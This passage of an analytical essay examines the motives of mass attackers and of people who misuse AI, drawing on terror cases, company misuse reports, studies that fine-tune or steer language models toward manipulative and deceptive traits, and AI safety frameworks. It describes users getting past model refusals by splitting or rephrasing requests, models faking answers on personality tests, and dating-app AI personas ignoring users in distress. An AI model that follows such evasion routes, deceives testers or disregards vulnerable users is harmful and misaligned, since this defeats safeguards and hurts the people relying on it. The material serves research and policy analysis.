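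Prosecutors accused Daniel Park, 32, of sending Bartkus explosive materials and staying with him for two weeks while they experimented in a garage. The two had met in online forums for anti-natalists, who oppose having children. Relatives told investigators that Park had been making statements in favour of death since high school. He died in custody in June 2025, so no jury considered the charges against him either. The Kent Reporter's *Kent man charged in fertility clinic bombing died by suicide* (2025) reports the medical examiner's ruling that his death was a suicide.

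Three days before Park arrived, Bartkus asked an AI chat program about explosives, according to the complaint. How much this helped him is unclear. Park had allegedly been buying materials since 2022, more than two years earlier, and no public evidence shows that the bomb depended on the program's answers.

Other people had chances to stop the attack. Campbell, in *What we know about the man*, quotes the local police chief, who thought that people in Bartkus's chat rooms must have known he was up to something and should have reported him. Ding and colleagues report that his relatives knew about the experiments in the garage but did not raise concerns with officials. In Chicago in 1972, by contrast, the people who knew about the plot went to the police. A conspirator who confides mainly in people who share his views, or in a machine, is less likely to be turned in.

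### Other attackers who used chatbots

ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb*, published by the counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague in October 2026, counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It also mentions interviews in which militants from the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram said they used chatbots a lot to improve their operations. The count is weak evidence on whether AI is making attacks more common, because so many people now use chatbots that some attackers were bound to be among them.

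People reported to have used AI to plan attacks had the same motives as earlier attackers. Las Vegas police said that Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier who shot himself in a truck that then exploded outside a hotel on 1 January 2025, had used ChatGPT in his planning. In his notes he called the explosion a "wake-up call" for the country and wrote that he needed to clear his mind of the comrades he had lost and the lives he had taken. He may not have wanted to kill anyone but himself. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism found that a group aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT for research before the deadly explosion at Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. In August 2026, Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager suspected of planning a school attack because of extremist beliefs, and alleged that he may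 have used AI to plan it.

On 10 February 2026, according to Canadian authorities, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother, then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* describes a lawsuit against OpenAI alleging that she had acted out the shooting dozens of times in conversations with ChatGPT. Associated Press' *ChatGPT exchanged nearly 29,000 messages with shooter before deadly Canada school attack* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, the conversations about mass violence lasted more than a year.

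If the allegations are true, something in these fantasies kept her coming back to them, perhaps pleasure in the victims' imagined suffering, a feeling of power, revenge, or the thought of becoming notorious. A lawsuit about a company's responsibility isn't designed to determine which. The transcripts might help, since they would record what she asked the chatbot to describe, and a person who wants victims to beg has different fantasies from one who wants to read headlines about the attack. Such records could be far better evidence of motive than a manifesto, because people write manifestos for an audience.

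### Studies of lone attackers

A few famous cases may be unusual, so researchers have also studied larger samples. The criminologist Paul Gill and two colleagues studied 119 people in the United States and Europe who had carried out or planned terrorist acts alone or nearly alone. About a third had a history of mental illness or personality disorder. In a later comparison, the figure for terrorists who belonged to groups was only about 3%. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since reporters search harder for signs of illness in people who acted alone. But groups probably turn away people who seem unstable, as the secret police forces of some dictatorships did.

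In 64% of Gill's cases, the attacker had told family or friends that he intended to do something of the kind. This is encouraging for prevention, but it also means that most of the people he told did not, or could not, stop him.

FBI researchers examined 63 people who opened fire in public places in the United States between 2000 and 2013. They could identify a grievance in 79% of cases, most often over a relationship or a job. About half of the shooters had shown suicidal thoughts or behaviour before the attack. A quarter had a confirmed diagnosis of a mental illness, and very few of those diagnoses involved psychosis (a loss of touch with reality). A separate study of 172 American mass shooters found that psychosis played no part in 69% of cases and a major part in 11%.

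These figures make attackers look more like angry, despairing people than like madmen or monsters, but they don't show that such people are dangerous. Suppose that one adult in 20 is suicidal at some point and has a serious grievance, and that one adult in a million will ever attempt a mass shooting. Even if every shooter came from the first group, 49,999 out of every 50,000 people in it would never attempt one.

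Despair lowers *c*, what the attacker stands to lose by attacking, because someone who already plans to die has little to fear from prison or the police. Despair alone doesn't give a suicidal person with a *w* of zero or more a motive to kill strangers, but it can make a mild or temporary hatred deadly. Punishment won't deter such a person, but treatment for depression might prevent the attack.

Some attackers want to be famous. The criminologist Adam Lankford identified about two dozen rampage shooters who had openly sought fame, and found that they tended to be younger than other shooters and to kill and wound more people. Fame-seekers have a reason to kill as many people as they can, since newspapers give more space to higher death tolls. But both fame and sending a message require survivors, so attackers with either motive should stop well short of wanting extinction. PBS News reports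 that Bartkus tried to broadcast his bombing live, which suggests that even he wanted people to see it.

A grievance against one group can also grow into hatred of everyone. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, analysed a 19-page manifesto and 135 forum posts by an attacker who had been active on an "incel" forum, where men who can't find sexual partners share their resentment of women. He complained about so many groups that observers could not agree on his motive. GNET concludes that he had combined these complaints into a general hatred of people. In terms of *w*, his weight for women may have been negative at first, and his weights for nearly everyone else may have become negative later. If this is common, some members of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual started out hating far fewer people.

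### Why terrorists would want everyone dead

Very few terrorists have a reason to want human extinction, but Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three kinds of belief that might provide one. These overlap with the types of people on Torres's list of those who might destroy the world, though the cases show more clearly how each belief can lead to something less than extinction.

Some religious groups think a corrupt world must end so that a better one can begin. Most of them wait for God to end it, and only those who believe they must act themselves are dangerous. Many of these dangerous groups, like Asahara's, expect a chosen few to survive. But some believe the physical world can end entirely because their souls will live on, and that belief gives them no reason to spare anyone.

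The radical environmentalist Pentti Linkola said he would press a button and sacrifice himself if it meant that millions of people would die, which is still far fewer than the eight billion alive. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose letter bombs killed three people, wanted to destroy industrial civilisation, not the human species. In an Irregular Warfare Initiative article for general readers, *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, Kallenborn and Ackerman describe RISE as trying to destroy humanity, but RISE planned to spare sixteen people.

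The third belief is that ending all life is the only way to end suffering. Someone acting on it has no obvious point at which to stop killing, because any survivors might suffer and have children who suffer too. The belief also has hardly any followers willing to use violence. In March 2025, two months before the bombing, Park posted on a forum asking other anti-natalists near his home to protest with him or just meet, and the post received no public comments.

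A person can want to kill everyone without having a belief system that calls for it. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that severe depression or trauma could make someone hate humanity so much that he wants a global murder-suicide, and that someone with delusions might think he has been instructed to end the world. The first possibility seems realistic because many of the lone attackers who have been studied wanted both to die and to kill others. But wanting to kill everyone is a large step from an ordinary murder-suicide, which usually involves particular victims, often the killer's own family.

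A terrorist might also cause a catastrophe without wanting one. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine saboteurs who wreck a project that is protecting the world, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. Environmentalists who think climate engineering is wrong might sabotage it without wishing anyone dead. Governments might also respond to a smaller attack in ways that increase the danger, perhaps by rushing a powerful AI system into service against the terrorists without its usual safeguards. These routes need much less skill than building a doomsday weapon, but they work only if some other disaster is already close. They also widen the range of motives that could matter, because an ordinary fanatic or someone with a grudge against an employer could set them off.

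Even more people might try to establish a permanent dictatorship. Kallenborn and Ackerman expect that some terrorist leaders would gladly rule the world if they saw a chance. Asahara was one such leader, and he is better understood as a would-be dictator with a doomsday prophecy than as someone who wanted human extinction.

### How often cruelty appears

None of the four main cases offers clear evidence of someone who killed, or planned to kill, because he enjoyed others' suffering. Strong beliefs were an important motive for Asahara, the founders of RISE and Bartkus. Grievance was an important motive for Asahara and, if he was guilty, for Ivins. Bartkus was in despair, and Ivins seems to have been too. The behavior closest to sadism was Asahara's bullying of other pupils at school and Ivins's harassment of women, but neither explains the attacks.

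Enjoyment is easier to find among school shooters. Survivors of the 1999 attack on Columbine High School in Colorado remembered the two student attackers, Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, laughing and taunting people before shooting them. Harris had written in his journals that he wanted to kill mankind, and the pair had planned to kill hundreds of people with bombs, which failed to go off properly. An FBI psychologist who studied the case came to regard Harris as a psychopath and Klebold as a depressed boy who wanted to die. If that reading is right, Harris's cruelty and Klebold's despair together led to an attack that Klebold, at least, might never have carried out alone.

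Euronews' *EU warns of new youth-led online terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (2026) reports that officials have also warned about young people who look for violent thrills online. These young people may enjoy the excitement rather than anyone's pain.

Sadists may be rare in these cases partly because they want living victims, and a bomb kills strangers quickly, often out of the bomber's sight. Researchers trying to find people who would use powerful AI to cause suffering might do better to study serial killers who tortured their victims, or the online groups that blackmail children into hurting themselves, than people who wanted to end the world.

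There are also far too few cases to say how common each motive is. If half of all people who attempt mass killing were clearly driven by sadism, four cases chosen at random would include none of them about 6% of the time, so the record gives some reason to doubt a share that high. If the true share were a quarter, the chance would be 32%, so the absence of such a case would not be surprising. These four cases were not chosen at random, however. They are famous because they were strange or frightening. One of the people blamed may also have been innocent, and the evidence about motives comes from propaganda, court papers and the memories of people who already knew the outcome.

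The record also leaves out anyone who gave up. In 1985, a man who wanted to kill everyone but had no idea how would probably have left no trace. If AI gives such people a way to try, attackers in the next few decades could have quite different motives from those in the last few.

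## Evidence from AI systems: recorded misuse and tests of models

AI companies ban people who use their models to do harm, and some publish reports on what those people did. The reports cover many more people than the few attackers known to have consulted chatbots, though most of the cases involve much less harm. Researchers have also tested whether models detect malice in their users and whether models can acquire malicious traits.

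### Profit

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. The table sorts the cases by apparent motive and leaves out rival companies' attempts to copy Anthropic's models.

| Type of misuse | Cases | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 6 | Profit (3), espionage (2), politics (1) |
| Influence campaigns | 9 | Politics, with some firms working for pay |
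| Surveillance | At least 9 | Mostly state security |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | Military |
| Biological research | 5 | Unclear |
| Fraud | 1 | Profit |

Some of the profit-seekers were hackers linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal network that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company. In another attack, AI agents did nearly all of the work, and the hackers reached data belonging to about 200 of a software firm's customers. They also claimed they could remotely control car chargers an energy company had installed in people's homes. Someone who wanted harm for its own sake might have used that access to cause damage, but Anthropic reports no such damage.

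The fraud case is an even clearer example of callous self-interest. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas posing as people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas chatted with at least 25,000 users, who had to buy coins to keep talking after using up their quota. When some users told a persona that they were seriously ill or in acute distress, it stayed in character. The studio's owners needed users to keep paying, not to suffer, and apparently didn't care what happened to them.

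Older reports document similar schemes. Anthropic (2025) describes a shop for stolen payment cards, a romance scam bot and services that create false identities. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten cases, including a job scam apparently run from Cambodia.

Anthropic argues that AI has cut the skill and labour a cyberattack requires while leaving the payoff much the same, so targets that once weren't worth attacking now are. In the earlier model of the hospital attack, such a change mostly brings in callous people, and the cases fit this. But most computer crime was probably for profit before AI too, so the cases don't show that the mix of motives has changed.

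### People who work for states

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two propaganda campaigns that had used ChatGPT. Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and used them to publish nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Russian operators ran a fake research organisation, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the campaigns 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity, and that they were the first it had reported that it considered high-impact.

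OpenAI described at least seven other influence campaigns earlier in 2026. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers four, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* covers two from China, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers one. One of the Chinese campaigns spread complaints that data centres were raising American families' electricity bills, which is far less serious than mass killing. Google also sees a lot of use by governments, and reported in January 2025 that hackers working for Iran used its Gemini models more than hackers working for any other state.

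Even when a state's aim is clear, the people working towards it may have different motives. The Russian campaign in Latin America hired local researchers, and *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that they apparently "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". One of the espionage groups in Anthropic's report included two computer science undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive hacking. That student may have cared more about getting the job than about the Chinese government's aims.

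In a more disturbing case, a small Russian team was building a swarm of exploding drones. They designed the software to select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. Anthropic thinks they were freelancers, and eight of their nine accounts contained only ordinary freelance work. They may have hated Ukrainians, believed they were defending their country, or wanted the money, and their code would have looked much the same in each case.

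In two surveillance cases, Chinese security officials used Claude to track dissidents abroad, and an Iranian organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in one year. Some of those involved may have believed their targets were enemies of the state, while others may just have wanted to please a supervisor. A personality test for sadism would probably miss most of them, as it would most of the ordinary perpetrators of past atrocities.

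### Harassment and cruelty

The recorded case that most resembles deliberate cruelty is a political cyberattack by a French-speaking hacker, who targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The hacker then combined the stolen data with tens of millions of records from other breaches, including national health identifiers, and built a search engine for looking up people affiliated with a political movement by name.

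The hacker published this data instead of selling it privately, as a thief might have. This exposed the movement's supporters to anyone who wanted to threaten them, which was probably the purpose. That suggests a negative *w* for those people, but we don't know why the hacker would want to harm them. The hacker might have enjoyed frightening them, believed they deserved it or hoped to weaken the movement before an election.

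A set of Iranian surveillance tools shows another possible sign of spite. Most of the tools stole passwords or messages, but one command wiped a drive, and other code destroyed a named person's browser data. Destroying data gives a spy no new information, but it can hide evidence of a break-in, so spite is not the only plausible explanation.

Cruelty may be rare in these reports partly because of what they cover. Anthropic's report has sections on cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the copying of models. None of these would cover a teenager who makes fake nude pictures of a classmate, or a man who gets a chatbot to write messages designed to drive his former girlfriend to suicide. One would most expect to find sadists in such cases, because the user can see the effect on a living victim.

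### What the reports miss

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and it warns that they are not typical. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises an analysis of a larger set, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. About 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI to write malware or similar tools. Because this figure counts techniques, it does not distinguish spies from thieves or from people who enjoy damaging strangers' computers.

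Companies can report only the people they catch. Anthropic treats open malice as a sign that a user is unsophisticated, because a more capable user can present dangerous work as medicine or ordinary programming. The users who admit they want to cause harm are therefore likely to be the least competent, and the patient, self-controlled people who worry Althaus and Baumann most are likely to be missing from company reports.

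Some misuse continues where AI companies can't see it. A consultant used Claude to build Mali's intelligence service a system that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards, nearly the whole country. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs on a local AI model and still works. People who use only publicly downloadable models have no account that a company could ban.

Companies also have to infer motives from behaviour. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that its investigators look at patterns of activity instead of single exchanges. These patterns help to distinguish a hacker from a security researcher, who may ask identical individual questions, but they are less useful for telling a callous hacker from a spiteful one if both steal the same files.

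The biological cases are the most relevant to catastrophe and the hardest to interpret. One scientist spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Another customer used it to draft a grant application on how relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system. Both projects could help develop either vaccines or weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and points out that thousands of people worked for the Soviet biological weapons programme without knowing its purpose. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

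None of the recorded cases was a catastrophe, and nobody involved clearly wanted one. But these reports, like the record of past attacks, leave out anyone who has not yet had the means to attempt one.

### Users' traits and minor misuse

Threat reports don't include personality tests, and studies that measure traits have mostly looked at students' use of AI. Greitemeyer and Kastenmüller (2023) found that university students with higher dark triad scores were more willing to pass off a chatbot's writing as their own. Song and Liu (2025) surveyed students at art universities in Sichuan, China, and found that those with darker traits tended to commit more academic misconduct and use AI more heavily, though heavy use is often not misuse.

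These studies fit the earlier finding that people high in D cheat more. But a dishonest essay does little harm to others, so the studies can't show whether the same people would use AI to hurt anyone, or which trait would matter most if they did.

A newer study included a game that is closer to an attack, though it didn't involve AI misuse. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment*, gave 318 people personality questionnaires and a series of tasks. In the game, each participant played a hacker who secretly takes control of resources from a computerised defender. How long participants kept control barely predicted their dark triad scores, so people with dark traits don't seem to be much better or worse at this sort of attack. Because everyone had to play the hacker, the game could not show who would choose to be one.

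### Whether a model notices malice

A model that recognised malicious users could refuse to help them, whatever their motive. Claude often refused in the cases Anthropic reports. It refused to name real people as militants for a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic who wanted the security forces to act against them. It refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance tools, but did worse when the developer split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. In a Chinese case, it refused to write a police report, but when the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance on ten private citizens whom the police might intercept, interrogate or watch.

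Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Company You Keep*, tested how models' responses change as a user's malice becomes easier to see. They wrote 64 scenarios based on a dark triad questionnaire, each in mild, medium and severe versions, for 192 prompts in all. In each prompt, the user describes something he has already done and asks the model to agree that it was fine. One user, for example, has told two friends that each was complaining about the other, so that both would come to him for comfort.

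The researchers gave the prompts to four models and had a fifth, GPT-4o, classify the 768 answers. It classified 90.4% as corrective (challenging the behaviour), 3.8% as reinforcing, 5.1% as ambivalent and 0.8% as refusals. Three people independently labelled 55 of the answers, and their majority label matched GPT-4o's 83% of the time.

The models differed most on the mild prompts. Qwen3-Next, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, corrected every severe case but reinforced 23% of the mild ones. Llama 3.3, from Meta, was eight times as likely to reinforce a mild case as a medium one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reinforced none of the 192 cases, and GPT-5 very few. These differences matter because a malicious user can choose which model to use. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, the developers of a platform for scientists had set it to use a more permissive competitor for any question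 that Claude would refuse.

Some of the mild cases, however, may not have needed correcting. In one, a user says he is honest with his parents about his brother's financial risks and his sister's overspending, and asks whether it is natural that they trust his judgement more. Qwen praised him, while Claude listed "red flags" in how he described himself. He might be manipulating his parents, or he might just be answering their questions. All 192 prompts were meant to express a dark trait, so a model that criticised every user would have got a perfect score. A better test would include users who did similar things for good reasons.

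The prompts also differ from real misuse. Claude drafted them and the researchers edited them, so the test shows how models respond to fictional malicious users, not how real ones behave. The fictional users confess and ask for approval, whereas the Iranian developer concealed what he was building. None is meant to represent a sadist or a purely spiteful person, because the questionnaire the prompts are based on covers only the dark triad.

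### Training a model to be malevolent

Someone who controlled a model might train it to reflect his outlook, so that it would stop refusing and make ruthless choices without detailed orders. Lulla and colleagues tested how little training it takes to change a model's answers. They used fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Each example paired a statement from a questionnaire on dark traits with the most malevolent possible answer. There were 36 statements on Machiavellianism, 40 on narcissism and up to 64 on psychopathy.

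They did this with seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They made eight versions of each, 56 in total: one for each dark trait, one for all three together, and four "light" versions trained on the opposite answers. They tested these versions with a questionnaire that shared no statements with the training data, a set of moral dilemmas, and a game that rewarded lying. The table compares the original models with those trained on all three dark traits.

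| Measure | Original models | After dark training |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (1–5) | 2.73 | 3.99 |
| Narcissism (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.76 |
| Psychopathy (1–5) | 2.16 | 3.57 |
| Accepted harm that no greater good could justify | 22% | 44% |
| Accepted harm for a greater good | 50% | 72% |
| Selfish lies, out of 3 chances | 1.03 | 1.44 |

Whichever dark trait the researchers trained, the models scored highest on Machiavellianism. Models trained to be Machiavellian also gave answers that reported much more pleasure in other people's pain. On a scale where 5 means the most pleasure (the reverse of the paper's scoring), their average rose from 1.36 to 3.61, a larger rise than for the models trained to be psychopathic. A callous but not sadistic owner who trained a model to be as manipulative as himself might therefore get one that also gave sadistic answers.

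Lulla and colleagues argue that the models mirror human antisocial behaviour, and there are some similarities. In the human study, enjoying others' pain was the strongest predictor of a high dark triad score, and people who told more selfish lies tended to be a little more narcissistic. The models trained to be narcissistic also lied the most.

But the human pattern for narcissism is too weak to be a good standard for comparison. When the researchers used it to predict narcissism in people whose data had not been used to fit it, it did slightly worse on average than guessing the same score for everyone. Accepting harm for a greater good was linked to Machiavellianism in humans, but among the models it was about as common after training in psychopathy as in Machiavellianism (71% for both), and only slightly less common after training in narcissism (68%).

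Questionnaire scores may also be weak evidence of what a model would do. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, tested seven models in imagined situations, such as applying for a job at a psychological treatment centre. Most gave less malevolent answers when a good impression would help them, and more malevolent ones when a bad impression would. A trained model that agrees with cruel statements may similarly have learned which character to play. It could still cause real harm while playing that character, but it is unclear how far the character would carry over to other tasks.

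### Exploitation and deception

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, used a sparse autoencoder to alter the internal activity of Llama 3.3. This tool separates a model's activity into patterns called features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. The model responded to 140 questionnaire statements, first in the role of a manipulative character and then in the role of a kind one. The researchers picked three features that were much more active in the first role, with labels such as "manipulation and control", and amplified them while the model took new tests.

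The researchers also told the model to act as a Machiavellian character. The table gives its average scores on a scale of 1 to 5, including those for its answers to 12 everyday situations in which it could behave well or badly.

| Measure | Normal | Features amplified | Told to play the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad choices in everyday situations | 1.38 | 2.15 | 4.83 |
| Callousness | 1.77 | 3.73 | 5.00 |
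| Pleasure in others' pain | 1.25 | 2.33 | 4.42 |
| Understanding of others' emotions | 3.92 | 3.50 | 4.27 |

Amplifying the features made the model much more callous, but its answers still expressed little pleasure in anyone's pain. It also kept most of its understanding of emotions, as manipulative people do. Giving it a character to play had a far larger effect on the first three measures, so a malicious owner might not need any technical skill if the model accepted the role.

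With the features amplified, the model became much more willing to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage and to take credit for a team's work. Surprisingly, its answers did not change in the two situations that Berg and Lulla class as deception: letting a colleague take the blame for something and hiding a car's defect from a buyer. They conclude that exploitation and deception may depend on different processes within the model.

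Amplifying the features had no effect in a separate lying game either, but that result means little because even telling the model to be Machiavellian made no difference there. The everyday situations are better evidence because the model's answers to them can change. Its average of 4.83 when playing the character would be impossible if its two deception scores had stayed at 1, yet amplifying the features left those scores unchanged.

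The separation still depends partly on what counts as deception. Amplifying the features made the model willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner in one of the moral dilemmas. It also made the model more willing to let a useful misunderstanding continue, which the researchers class as exploitation even though it also leaves someone with a false belief. The dilemmas are an unreliable measure because the model also accepted more harm when the researchers turned the same three features down.

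In Lulla and colleagues' study, by contrast, fine-tuning increased both ruthlessness and lying, and Llama 3.3 was one of the models they trained. Exploitation may therefore increase without deception only under some methods, or only when the change is fairly small. Berg and Lulla could not test a much larger change, because amplifying five features at the same strength made the model incoherent in most of the everyday situations. If a model can become more ruthless without lying more, a test for lying would be a poor way to find out whether someone had made it ruthless, since it might answer honestly and still exploit people.

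## How threat models and safety frameworks treat motive

Security analysts often break a threat down into intent, capability and opportunity, all of which must be present. Intent is what someone means to do, capability is the skill and equipment to do it, and opportunity is the chance to use them. A skilled burglar is no danger to a house if he wants to rob it but is in prison, or if he is free but has no interest in robbing it.

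Intent is what a person means to do, and motive is why they want to do it. Two people might both intend to shut down a hospital's computers, one to collect a ransom and the other to make the patients suffer. An analyst who recorded only their intent would miss that difference.

A version of this breakdown made for AI looks at people's preferences, their willingness to act on them and their resources:

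- **Preferences** are what a person or group wants. The analyst asks how much closer to catastrophe the world would be if they got it.
- **Willingness** is how far they would go, and especially whether they would destroy property, hurt people or destabilise society.
- **Resources** are the money, talent and computing equipment they could use to develop or run a powerful AI system.

This splits intent in two, because many people have extreme views and never act on them. Opportunity mostly becomes part of resources, since access to a powerful enough AI system gives someone both the means and the chance. Resources can change much faster than either part of intent. A billionaire might fund a small extremist group, or one of its members might get a job at an AI company and steal a model. Computing power gets cheaper every year, so it would be a mistake to watch only the groups that are already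 rich.

### Risk-conducive preferences

A risk-conducive preference is one that would make an existential catastrophe or a suffering risk more likely if it were satisfied. The framework ranks these preferences by how directly they would do so, with the most direct at zero:

- **Order 0** preferences would cause a catastrophe directly if fully satisfied. A doomsday cult that wants humanity to die out has one. So does a government that wants its ideology enforced forever.
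- **Order 1** preferences would make a catastrophe much more likely. For example, some people want humanity to go back to hunting and gathering. This would not itself kill everyone, but the survivors would be more vulnerable to extinction and might never rebuild.
- **Order 2 and above** covers preferences that raise the risk indirectly. A politician who is desperate to win elections might manipulate and monitor the public, which could eventually lead to a permanent dictatorship.

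The ranking depends on what would happen if a preference were fulfilled, not on how malevolent it is. A negative utilitarian who wants to end all life out of compassion has an order 0 preference, while a man who torments his former wife may have no risk-conducive preference at all. We therefore can't infer someone's motive from the order of their preference. The ranking also doesn't distinguish extinction from a world of endless torture, since both are order 0.

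The highest-ranked preferences don't necessarily carry the most risk either. Suppose a cult wants everyone dead and has a one in a million chance of succeeding. A head of state has a one in ten chance of winning a war he badly wants, and his victory would lead to an existential catastrophe one time in 1,000. His preference is only order 2, but he adds 100 times as much risk as the cult. Order 2 and above also includes many common preferences. Most companies want more profit and nearly everyone wants less crime, so these preferences are worrying only in people or companies that have a lot of power or would do almost anything to satisfy them.

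The table applies the framework to four kinds of people.

| Who | Preferences | Willingness | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadist | Order 0 if he wants suffering without limit, otherwise often unranked | Greater when harm is easy and anonymous | Usually only his own |
| Spiteful loner | Order 0 if he hates everyone, unranked if he hates one person | High if he has nothing to lose | Few, but AI could add a lot |
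| Profit-seeking criminal | Order 2 or above | High while crime pays | Sometimes large |
| Fanatical group | Order 0 or 1, depending on its beliefs | High, sometimes including death | Money, recruits and perhaps a state |

A sadist's place in the ranking depends on how many victims he would want. An online troll, for example, may be content to upset a few strangers a day. The loner's place can change over time. A man who only wants to ruin his old employer is not a danger to humanity, but he could become one if his resentment spread to everybody, as seems to have happened with the attacker from the incel forum.

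On his own, the criminal is probably the least dangerous of the four, but he might steal an AI model and sell it to any of the others. An analyst who rated each person separately would miss this risk.

The fanatical group has the worst combination. Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and members prepared to kill. Aum's hope of surviving a nuclear war was at least an order 1 preference, and it was order 0 if Asahara wanted to rule the survivors forever.

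### What the official frameworks measure

The leading AI companies publish frameworks for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. In them, the companies classify potential misusers mainly by skill, resources and access, and write very little about why anyone would want to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets out several levels of dangerous capability and recommends what every leading developer should be able to show at each. The table lists the people the safeguards should stop.

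| What the AI can do | Whom the safeguards should stop |
|---|---|
| Help make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small groups with "basic technical backgrounds" |
| Help design new ones | A "well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Automate research on AI itself | All users, "including those backed by top-tier states", and malicious insiders |

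A bitter chemistry graduate and a devout one who expects to go to heaven would both belong in the first row. Anthropic refers to "malicious employees" in the last row, but does not distinguish those who want money from those who want revenge.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic comes slightly closer to discussing motive. It notes that people sometimes attempt mass murder for "a variety of (sometimes known, sometimes unknown) motivations", but it doesn't sort these motivations or estimate how many people have them. It also acknowledges that uncertainty about attackers' characteristics and skills makes it hard to know how much its models would help them.

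Anthropic also assumes that someone without expertise would need to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. It therefore worries most about jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that work reliably on many different questions. Anthropic bases this assumption on how complicated the weapons are. If the assumption is right, the attacker's persistence matters too, and a patient fanatic is a much greater threat than an angry man who loses interest after a weekend.

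OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "high" threshold for biological or chemical capability if it gives meaningful help to "novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" (quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*). The corresponding threshold for cyberattacks depends on what the model can automate, not on who the attacker is. In August 2026, OpenAI decided from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It did not need evidence that anyone was planning an attack.

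The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly sets its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by how much a model would help people with low to medium resources.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers should assess the risk of weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. The code describes misusers only as malicious. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit the code and California law, uses the same word when it refers to lowering "the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Developers should also specify which attackers their security is meant to keep out, but the code distinguishes insiders from outsiders without separating attackers by motives such as greed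 or hatred.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review by more than 100 experts, sorts malicious uses by the kind of harm. Its headings cover criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The kind of harm gives some clues about motive, because people who run scams usually want money. But a terrorist and an extortionist could use the same cyberattack.

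Companies do name motives when they report on people they have caught. For instance, Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse refers to "financially motivated criminals" and "politically motivated individuals". They can do this because investigators can review months of someone's activity, whereas a company setting a threshold has to plan for people it has never met.

### Why leave motive out

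The strongest reason to leave motive out is that a company can't observe it. The people in Anthropic's September report often lied about what they were doing. One user in China posed as an American defence manufacturer while drafting a specification for a weapon to intercept torpedoes. A procurement manager in Moscow wanted German magnetometers for a Russian customer and claimed they were for biomedical research. Most of his requests were for information such as price quotes and supplier lists, which would look innocent coming from any user.

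Capability is much easier to measure than motive. Anthropic gave volunteers two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. That is about 2.5 times as high, a little below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times, and every participant still made critical mistakes. The test could measure how much the model helped whether or not the volunteers wanted a weapon. Nobody could run a similar trial to study motive, because it would require a representative group of would-be mass murderers.

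Limits on capability also work regardless of the attacker's motive. A filter that keeps a model from explaining how to grow a dangerous virus stops sadists, fanatics and curious teenagers alike. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how well the developer tests them. On this view, a company that spends its time guessing at motives is neglecting its safeguards, which it can control.

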